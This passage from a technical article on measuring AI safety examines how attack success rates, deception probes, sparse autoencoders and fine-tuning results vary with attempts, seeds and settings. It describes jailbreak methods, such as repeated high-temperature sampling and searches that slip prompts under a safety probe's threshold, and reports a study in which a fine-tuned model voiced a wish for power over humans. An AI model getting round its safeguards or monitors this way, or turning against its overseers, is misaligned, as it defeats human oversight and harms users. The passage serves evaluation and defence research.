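| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |

The right way to count successes depends on the attacker. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, so best-of-*K* describes that risk better. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made this point about agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the average success rate in those tests rose from 57% to 80% when the evaluators repeated the attacks.

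Large red-teaming competitions (contests to break a model's safeguards) are an extreme case. CAISI helped to analyse one in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and every model was hijacked at least once. With an average of about 19,000 attempts per model, even a 1 in 5,000 chance of success on each independent attempt would give a 98% chance of hijacking a model at least once. We can therefore learn very little about how often a single attempt works from the fact that every model failed.

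### Comparing 0.89 with 0.31

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues on Generation Exploitation, an attack that samples responses under many decoding settings. Huang and colleagues compared it with GCG, an automated search for text to add to a request. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

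Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the worst of these, and a judge labelled it. GCG collected only one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this comparison to a medical study that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. GCG's search went through 500 candidate texts for each request, so a fairer test could have counted the best result from 392 of those candidates.

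They then checked how much of the advantage came from the number of attempts. They drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under every decoding setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 0.2 under most settings and changed only at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 success rate rose with temperature.

The average success rate can stay the same while best-of-49 success rises, if the successes spread over more requests. Suppose that at a low temperature the model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. One-shot and best-of-49 success are both 20%. At a higher temperature, it complies 84% of the time with the original 20 and 4% of the time with the others. One-shot success is still 20%, because 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.2. But a request with a 4% chance per attempt has an 86% chance of succeeding at least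 once in 49 attempts, so best-of-49 success rises to 89%.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in individual requests. At higher temperatures, the success probability fell for many requests, while for others it rose from practically zero to slightly above zero. On the smaller 7B chat model, one-shot success rose with temperature, so the decoding settings themselves had some effect there.

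If repeated sampling can produce such high rates, a new attack should have to beat it. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent them, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2.0. The model complied with 83% of them at least once. In the earlier comparison, which allowed about 50 attempts, the best method scored 88% on this model and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% isn't reliable.

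The 83% also overstates the danger because some of the "harmful" requests in that set are harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. In the published comparison, this model complied with 31% of the requests on the first attempt.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, using 50 requests from AdvBench. Llama 2 7B complied with none of them when it gave one answer to each. When it gave 100 answers to each at a temperature of 0.8, a common default, a judge based on the Qwen3 model found at least one success for 50% of the requests, while an informal check by hand found about 42%. Counting any answer without a refusal phrase as a success gave 100%. Extra attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success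 in 100 harmless answers.

### How success grows with more attempts

Putting a published one-shot rate into the best-of-*K* formula usually overestimates the risk from a persistent attacker, because *p* varies between requests, and the ones that almost never succeed lower the overall success rate.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of *p* with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. For large *K*, the success rate is then approximately

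$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers, and the fraction containing it is a constant. How fast the success rate grows depends on *α*. When *α* is small, many requests have a *p* close to zero, so extra attempts raise the success rate slowly.

For example, *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 4 give an average one-shot success rate of 9%. If every request had exactly that chance, best-of-100 success would be above 99.9%. If the chances instead follow the Beta distribution, it is about 74%, and 1,000 attempts raise it only to about 89%. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of requests that still fail by 10<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 2.5.

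Which of two attacks is stronger can therefore depend on the number of attempts. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to a prompt did worse than another attack, ADV-LLM, on a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

Their best method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. Predictions for much larger numbers of attempts need more caution, because a Beta distribution implies that every request will eventually succeed. If the model never complies with some requests, the success rate will level off below 100%, and 100 attempts per request are too few to distinguish a success probability of zero from one in 10,000.

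### Running the search again

So far, *p* has been the chance that an existing attack succeeds. Many attacks have to search for a prompt that works, using random numbers to create and select candidates. After the search, an evaluator can replay the winning prompt repeatedly, but this only measures how much the responses to that prompt vary. A new search would probably find a different prompt.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured this second kind of variation. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same search three times with different seeds against Vicuna-7B, an older open model, with no added defence. Each run tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviours. The correlation between two runs' successes and failures was 0.62 on average, where 1 would mean that exactly the same behaviours succeeded. When they graded identical responses twice, the correlation was 0.926.

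The search succeeded about 74% of the time. At that rate, a correlation of 0.62 means about 15 of the 100 behaviours had different outcomes in the two runs, compared with about 3 for regrading, so most of the disagreement came from the attack. Rounding probably added a little, since 6.3% of the greedy responses changed when Alotaibi and Ahmed replayed saved prompts in different batches.

Random variation between runs can make one defence appear to beat another. If a search on 100 behaviours is run twice and 15 outcomes change, each equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of √15, or about 3.9 points. If each defence faced only one such search, a gap of less than about 7.6 points between them could then easily be chance.

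Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven defences, with three searches against each. They also repeated the whole experiment with a different attack, in which another language model rewrites the request. These are the success rates for four of the defences:

| Defence | Original search | Attacker model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% |
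| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| Separate guard model that checks for harm | 3% | 19% |

With no defence, the original search's success rate had a margin of error of 69% to 79%, and five of the seven defences fell within that range. The vote had a modest effect and the guard model a very large one. Against the attacker model, the system prompt did best, although it had seemed useless against the original search. The attacker model tried only about a thirtieth as many candidates, which probably explains its lower success in most rows but can't explain why it beat the guard model more often than the original search did.

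A defence can seem to make a model less safe because of how the search ran. On Llama 2 7B, the original search succeeded 15% of the time with no defence and 50% of the time against the vote. But each search against a defence started from the prompts that the undefended search had found and improved them. The resulting prompts succeeded 42% of the time when Alotaibi and Ahmed tried them on the undefended model, compared with 53% with the vote. Most of the 35-point gap therefore came from the stronger prompts.

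Other studies also find large differences between searches. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) reports that an automated search for failures in an agent found between 0 and 16 of them across five seeds, and that no setting was consistently best. The average settled after three or four seeds, but with only five in total, the last one could hardly have moved it much. Monteuuis and colleagues also used five seeds and found spreads of up to 20 percentage points for most combinations of attack, model and judge, and 50 points in one case. They had only ten prompts, so a 20-point spread is a difference of two prompts.

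By contrast, differences in hardware and hosting seem to have little effect on the overall attack success rate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts the effect at no more than 1% to 3% on the JailbreakBench benchmark.

An error bar can include the random variation between search runs if the evaluator has run the search several times. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) does this with a bootstrap, which simulates new experiments by drawing at random from the results of the real one. Each of its 10,000 simulated experiments draws a new set of search runs and test items, allowing repeats, and recalculates the success rates. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. The three attacker models stay fixed, so the interval doesn't cover what a different attacker model might achieve.

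Reporting only the best version of an attack can also overstate its success rate. Suppose ten versions each have a 50% chance of succeeding on each of 50 requests. Each version's score has a standard error of 7 points, so the best of the ten will score about 61% on average, through luck alone. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting how far the best version's score is above the average, and the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds. This share can be much higher than the best version's score if different versions work on different requests.

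### What happened when researchers reran published attacks

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn published descriptions of 30 attacks into working code, then tested each attack, matching the original paper's settings as closely as possible. On average, the new success rates were 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. Individual rates differed from the published ones by an average of about 6 points in either direction, and ranged from 16 points below to 20 above.

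The average difference is near zero partly because another agent tried to improve any first version that scored more than 10 points below the published figure. Surprisingly high scores got no equivalent check. The extra step applied to six attacks and reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the overall average would have been about 1.5 points below the published rates instead of slightly above them. That is still close, so the published figures don't seem to be greatly inflated, at least for these 30 attacks.

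Missing details in the papers made a much bigger difference. For five attacks, Fang and colleagues compared versions written from the paper alone with versions that also used the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the papers had reported 77.0%. These five included the attacks with the largest gains, so the gap is probably smaller for a typical attack. Fang and colleagues attribute the 20-point overshoot in the main test partly to stronger retries, and even a small change to a retry rule can affect how many chances an attack gets.

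They also ran all 30 attacks against ten models with one judge and one set of requests. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average success rate, 9%. Half of the attacks never worked on it, but one succeeded 82% of the time. An average over attacks can hide a serious weakness, especially if an evaluator tests only a few attacks.

Nguyen and colleagues reran eight attacks on three open models. They adapted the attacks to their own computing budget and did not try to reproduce the published scores. Their most useful result comes from changing the number of attempts for two attacks on Vicuna-7B:

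| Attack | Original settings | At most five candidate responses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 64% | 16% |
| DeepInception | 32% | 66% |

Rewriting originally ran five searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception produced one response. Under the new settings, rewriting ran one search and DeepInception produced five responses. This change moved rewriting from 32 points ahead of DeepInception to 50 points behind. Rewriting also had fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

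DeepInception's gain again shows how much requests differ in their chance of success. If every request had a 32% chance per attempt, five attempts would have succeeded on 85% of them, well above the observed 66%.

Neither project measured how much its results would vary if the whole experiment were repeated. A 6-point difference from a published score could come from a new random search, a different judge or a coding error, and one rerun isn't enough to tell which.

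### What zero successes can show

When no attack succeeds, the usual upper bound on the true success rate is the rate at which a result this clean would occur only 5% of the time. For *n* independent attempts, this means solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero successes on AdvBench's 520 requests would therefore give an upper bound of 0.57% with 95% confidence.

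Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this reasoning to work out which safety claims a clean result can support. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 independent prompts, and most public benchmarks have that many. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, which is more than any of the eight benchmarks Kaur reviewed has. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test with 520 prompts has a 59% chance of finding nothing.

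Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful for common harms but nearly useless for very rare ones. For a harm rate below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful response would not double the odds that the true rate is half that rate rather than the full rate. Kaur argues that developers need other kinds of evidence to rule out such rare harms, because a larger benchmark of the same type would not be feasible.

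All of these figures hold only if *n* counts independent trials, and extra answers to the same prompts can't replace new prompts. Suppose a model gives 100 safe answers to each of ten prompts. The 1,000 answers put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the average harm rate for those ten prompts. But with only ten prompts tested, up to 26% of similar prompts could still produce harm every time.

The share of prompts that fail is easily confused with the share of answers that are harmful. Kaur describes a published safety report in which Anthropic's Claude 2 gave five answers to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts (1.2%) were counted as failures. If one harmful answer was enough to count a prompt as a failure, between 0.24% and 1.2% of answers were harmful, and the report doesn't give enough information to narrow that range.

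Similarly, if a red-teamer sends 100 messages, adapting each to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A single campaign can still be strong evidence. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the team instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Developers can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by running the same campaign against a model they know to be unsafe.

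The 3/*n* bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. A model could pass every test prompt and still fail on most of what real attackers send, and more trials on similar prompts wouldn't reveal this. The bound is also limited to the attack method tested. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined all seven defences on Llama 2 7B, their original search failed in all 300 attempts. Those attempts were three runs on the same 100 behaviours, so the bound for new behaviours is closer to 3% than to 1%, and it applies only to that search.

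## Does a probe's accuracy depend on the seed?

The accuracy of the most common kind of probe on a fixed set of texts barely depends on the seed. It depends much more on the texts researchers train the probe on and the instructions they give the model while collecting its activations. Sparse autoencoders, another tool for interpreting activations, depend heavily on the seed.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

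To build a deception probe, a researcher collects texts labelled honest or deceptive, runs the model on each one and stores an activation vector *x* from one layer. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

If the score *s* is above a chosen threshold, the probe labels the text deceptive. Logistic regression picks the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise

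$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a deceptive text and −1 for an honest one. The sum is small when deceptive texts have high scores and honest ones have low scores. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and *λ* sets its strength.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it had been instructed to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. Each pair of training texts put the two instructions before the same statement. The model read the statement as fixed text and did not generate it, so the activations did not depend on a sampling seed.

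The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which many papers shorten to AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If two deceptive texts score 4 and 2 and two honest ones score 3 and 1, the deceptive text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) confirmed this baseline by testing probes that distinguish tests from ordinary use. Probes with randomly chosen weights had an AUROC near 0.5 in every layer of six models, over ten seeds.

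### Where the seed comes in

Regularised logistic regression minimises a bowl-shaped function with a single lowest point. The software therefore ends up with the same probe wherever it starts, if it runs for long enough.

Without the penalty, this guarantee can fail. An activation may have 4,000 numbers while the training set has only a few hundred texts, so many different sets of weights can separate the two classes perfectly. Doubling any such set of weights reduces the sum further, so the sum has no minimum, and the result depends on where the software starts and stops. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studied unregularised probes fitted by a related method, least squares. These probes put most of their weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary, and the link between those directions and the label did not replicate on new prompts.

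When a probe is itself a small neural network, its training loss has many local minima, so different starting weights can lead to different probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained each of their probe designs with 100 seeds. The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks and are scored by a weighted error rate that counts false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. Choosing the seed with the lowest validation error, instead of the median seed, reduced the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across designs, and by a median of 0.3 points. The design mattered more than the seed. With the median seed, the best design had an error of 2.5%, and a simple linear probe had an error of 6.4%.

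Kramár and colleagues describe that gap as more than 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed, but it is only about five times the average gain. Both gains understate how much the seeds differ, because the seed chosen on validation data was often not the best one, and the seed that did best on the test data was frequently much better.

For linear probes, published checks with three seeds mostly show small differences. *MIRAGE* (2026) fitted a logistic regression to detect when AI agents were encoding text, and its AUROC varied by no more than 0.006. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a dishonesty probe scored between 0.994 and 0.999 on a small Gemma model fine-tuned to give wrong answers. Before fine-tuning, the range was wider, from 0.720 to 0.746. A nearly perfect score has little room to vary, so its stability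 is weak evidence of how much a probe on a harder task would vary.

### The split into training and test data

Even when a probe's training has a single best solution, its accuracy depends on how the examples are split between training and testing. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used three seeds to vary this split for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The standard deviation of the AUROC was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models, but it rose to about 0.20 when the probes for two of the models were applied to a different dataset.

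Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used 200 pairs of sentences to test whether OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, represents moral meaning that depends on context. One pair contrasted lying to protect a brother with lying to humiliate him. The first experiment used one seed, and a replication added three more. Late in the part of training studied, probing accuracy averaged 76.9% across the four seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

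Each seed in the replication changed both the data split and the probe's starting weights, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But the split alone could easily explain the spread in accuracy, because the test set had only 40 pairs of sentences. If those 80 sentences were independent, the standard error of the accuracy would be 4.7 points.

The seed had a larger effect on when the ability seemed to appear. Accuracy first reached 70% at training step 4,000 for two of the seeds and at step 7,000 for the other two. Accuracy was rising slowly at this stage, so a small difference could move the step at which it reached 70% by thousands. Reblitz-Richardson also warns against naming a single best layer for a probe. In a larger model, many layers reached almost 100% accuracy on an easier task, and the most accurate layer changed with the probe's seed.

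### Rounding and generated text

On a fixed text, rounding changes the activations slightly, so it can change a probe's classification only on examples near the threshold. If 3 of 1,000 test examples are that close, accuracy can change by at most 0.3 percentage points. By comparison, a probe with 90% accuracy has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points from sampling those 1,000 examples.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured this effect with 768 probes that detect spam or classify the sentiment of film reviews. Khatri trained each probe under one combination of batch size and number format, then tested it under others. When the probes used activations from the end of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 points, a net change of five verdicts on the larger test set of 1,066 examples. Only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed.

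Verdicts changed much more often when the probes used activations from text that the model had generated, even with greedy decoding:

| Token the probe used | Verdicts changed, same text in both runs | Verdicts changed, different text | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th generated token | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

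Most of these changes cancel out in the accuracy figures, as flips do in a refusal rate. At the 20th token, 2.76% of all verdicts changed, about nine times the average change in accuracy. The changed verdicts matter for a monitor that decides whether to block a particular conversation.

Khatri's runs differed only through rounding, so most of the texts matched. With ordinary sampling, a new seed would change most texts. If verdicts changed at the same rate as in the last row of the table, about one in eight would be different. For a deception probe, a changed verdict may be correct, because one sampled answer may be deceptive and another honest. Researchers comparing two probes can avoid this problem by storing the answers and running both probes on them.

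Khatri trained each probe only once, so we can't tell from the study whether a new training seed would matter more than rounding. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than these, because their examples are harder and their false alarm rate must stay low.

### Choices that matter more than the seed

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of four choices. They then used analysis of variance, which calculates how much of the variation in AUROC goes with each choice, and repeated the analysis on a larger model from Meta:

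| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or deceptive | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Statements in the training data | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens whose activations the probe uses | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The remainder includes combinations of choices that work unusually well or badly together, such as a particular instruction with a particular set of statements. It is probably not seed noise, because the probes were regularised logistic regressions.

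The percentages also depend on which instructions and layers the researchers tried. They used instructions for many kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, but compared only three layers. Instructions that were more alike, or a wider range of layers, would have given different percentages.

The analysis also leaves out variation from sampling the answers, because all the probes were tested on the same 50 answers from each of three datasets. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.7 on 25 honest and 25 deceptive answers has a standard error of about 0.07. A new set of answers could therefore change the scores noticeably, even if the choice of instructions still mattered most.

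The instructions made the largest difference on questions from MASK, a benchmark that gives models a reason to lie. With the standard instructions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried many instructions on this dataset and reported the best result. But the increase of 0.32 is far larger than the seed differences in *MIRAGE*.

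Kramár and colleagues found that the length of the training texts had an even larger effect. One of their probe designs missed 87.9% of the attacks in very long prompts when trained only on short ones. A probe of the same type missed 1.3% when its training data included long prompts.

### The same accuracy from different directions

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space. Researchers sometimes treat this direction as the model's representation of a concept, and add it to the activations or remove it to change the model's behaviour. The probe's accuracy alone does not justify treating the direction as the model's representation, because several directions can classify the same texts equally well.

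The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. *MIRAGE* found a similarity of at least 0.998 between probes that differed only in their seed. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten toxicity probes on different sets of 500 comments, and their average similarity was only 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. A researcher who changed only the seed could therefore conclude that the direction was stable, even though new training examples would have changed it greatly.

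A simpler method is to average the activations for each class and subtract one average from the other. Researchers often find refusal directions this way, using harmful and harmless requests. The calculation uses no random numbers, so the result depends only on which examples are chosen. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) used 36 datasets to test how many examples the method needs. For most datasets, a direction from 150 pairs of examples had a similarity above 0.95 to one from 500 pairs.

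The smaller samples overlap because they came from the same 500 pairs, and this inflates the similarity. But pure noise would give only about 0.55, so the overlap can't explain most of the agreement. *RAPTOR* (2026) also found that methods based on averaging gave the most stable directions, on average across layers, when it dropped a random 20% of the examples. Neither result directly tests refusal directions, but both suggest that a researcher should check a refusal direction by redrawing the harmful and harmless requests.

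### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for one property that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder has no labels and tries to split activations into thousands of separate features. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a long list of feature strengths *z*, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

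Here *σ* is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. Training adjusts both sets of weights to bring the rebuilt activation *ĥ* close to the original. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a name, such as "deception".

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder has many local minima, so the seed can change which features it learns. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that one type of sparse autoencoder, trained to preserve the model's output, did not learn the same features with different seeds.

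Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the features of standard sparse autoencoders depend on the seed. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, but with different starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted the pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared for autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on a much smaller model.

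The overlap was higher with longer training, fewer features, and an older design that penalises the total strength of the active features. Even with nine autoencoders trained from different seeds on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight.

A feature can have a convincing explanation and still not reappear in another autoencoder. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's study responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test, but its closest match in the second autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else.

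In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features came back in nearly every run, a smaller group came back in almost none, and few fell in between. The average is higher than the 30% for Llama, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the model, the number of features and the matching rule were all different.

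The stable features also carried most of the useful information. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of features and measured how well the autoencoder could rebuild the activations, and how well GPT-2 could predict text from the rebuilt activations. Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many to allow for how rarely unstable features are active. Unstable features more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

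As a group, the unstable features still covered much the same region of the activation space from one seed to the next. For example, in a four-dimensional region, one autoencoder could have one feature along each axis, and another could have four features that each lie halfway between all the axes. The similarity between a feature from one and a feature from the other is at most 0.5, so none of them match, but both sets can describe the same activations.

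This limits what developers can conclude from a single named feature. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that sparse autoencoders could list every feature in a model, so that developers could check that the model will never lie. But even if a "deception" feature stays inactive during a conversation, the model may still represent deception through features that this autoencoder didn't learn. If an autoencoder has no deception feature, training it with another seed might produce one.

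A claim about the effect of changing a particular feature is safer, because the feature is a fixed vector once training is over, and any researcher can add it to the activations and measure the effect. A researcher who claims that the feature is the model's main representation of deception should at least check that it reappears with other seeds. If it reappears in all of five new runs, the 95% lower bound on its chance of reappearing is still only about 55%. But most features reappear either nearly always or almost never, so a few runs can usually show which group a feature belongs to.

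### When a repeatable result is misleading

A result can hold across seeds and still be misleading. Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise it took to bring a probe's accuracy below 60%. For the context-dependent moral probe, this amount fell from 4.65 to 2.46 between training steps 7,000 and 30,000. The standard deviation across the four seeds was at most 0.84 at either step, so the fall passed a test that Reblitz-Richardson had set in advance. But the decline disappeared when Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to match the changing size of the activations, so it was not evidence that the model's representation was becoming more fragile, and running more seeds would not have revealed this.

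Safety probes have a similar problem when attackers change the kind of text the probes must classify. One defence that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested was a linear probe on a middle layer of Vicuna-7B. It distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but it blocked none of the 300 prompts from three runs of an automated attack.

The attack accepted only prompts that scored below the probe's threshold, and it found one for every request in every run. Even without this targeting, the probe blocked only 30 of 800 prompts from searches against all seven defences and the undefended model. The AUROC of 0.93 was correct for plain requests but didn't apply to attacked ones.

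On Llama 2 7B, a probe of the same kind blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts, but most of those attacks would have failed anyway. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the model with no defence, they succeeded on only one of those 48 requests.

A threshold can also fail on new text despite a high AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the threshold on Vicuna's probe to block about 1% of ordinary instructions. At the same threshold, the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark, which resemble the harmful ones more closely than the ordinary instructions do.

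## Do findings about fine-tuned models survive a second training run?

Large effects of fine-tuning on safety usually reappear when researchers repeat the training, but can vary in size by several percentage points. Claims about how many models show an effect are less certain, because most studies train each model only once or twice.

### What a training seed controls

Researchers often fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights *W* alone and learns a small correction to them:

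$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

*A* and *B* are two narrow matrices, *r* is their width, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. Normally *B* starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins, and *A* starts with random numbers that the seed determines. The seed also sets the order of the training examples, which matters because each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced. If the developer uses dropout, the seed determines which numbers to zero at each step. When a developer retrains the existing weights instead of adding new ones, and doesn't use dropout, the seed controls only the order of the examples.

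Two training runs with the same seed can produce different models because some backward-pass kernels add numbers in whatever order the GPU's cores finish, so rounding varies between runs. Each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a small rounding difference can grow over many updates. An experiment that compares seeds therefore measures this effect combined with the effect of the seed.

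Repeating a fine-tuning run with a different seed can change a model's score substantially. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using three different seeds. The three resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same questions with greedy decoding. In the low-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the final line the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, so some of the drop came from formatting errors.

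They then calculated how many runs a comparison of two training methods would need. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of *σ*, a 90% chance of detecting a difference of Δ takes about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs per method. Their *σ* was 4.4 points and the largest effect they wanted to test was 6.3 points, which gives 11 runs per method, more than they could afford. Even the 4.4 is a rough estimate, because with only three runs its 95% interval stretches from 2.3 to 27.7.

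Other behaviour hardly changed between the three models, which all reasoned almost entirely in Greek and at similar length. A researcher therefore can't infer how much a safety score varies with the seed from how much accuracy or style does.

### Harmless data and five seeds

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much a safety score varies. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two harmless question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with five seeds for each combination. They saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. These runs and an extra experiment on Llama produced 150 checkpoints. Each checkpoint received 440 unsafe requests, and its harmfulness score was the share it fulfilled.

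Fine-tuning raised the average score substantially for both models on both datasets, but the exact score varied with the seed. It varied most for Llama after four passes through Dolly, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

Some of that range probably came from sampling the answers, because this test used a temperature of 0.7. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, the standard error from sampling is at most 2.0 points, so five tests of one unchanged model would typically span 4.6 points or less. The observed range was about twice that. But Fraser and colleagues selected this range as the largest of 40 (two models, two datasets, five checkpoints and two temperatures), so it overstates the usual effect of a seed.

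Seeds also complicated a comparison of temperatures. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges across seeds overlapped a lot. Fraser and colleagues warn that a team with only one fine-tuned model might have reached a different conclusion. This risk is serious when comparing one team's model at temperature zero with another team's at 0.7. It is smaller when a team tests the same model at both temperatures, because much of the seed's effect is common to both scores and cancels in the difference.

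The choice of training data had a clearer effect. In the extra experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with Llama's own. Across five seeds, fine-tuning on these answers damaged safety far less. This suggests that most of the damage comes from the unfamiliar content or style of the original answers, not from fine-tuning itself.

Fine-tuning didn't make every model more harmful. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca with five seeds, the resulting models were safer on average than the original, though their scores varied widely. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adds safeguards of its own.

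### Emergent misalignment on two seeds

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that expressed a wish for power over humans. The researchers used the term emergent misalignment for broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow bad task.

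Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) and got the same effect. On Betley and colleagues' eight main questions, 7.5% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after secure code.

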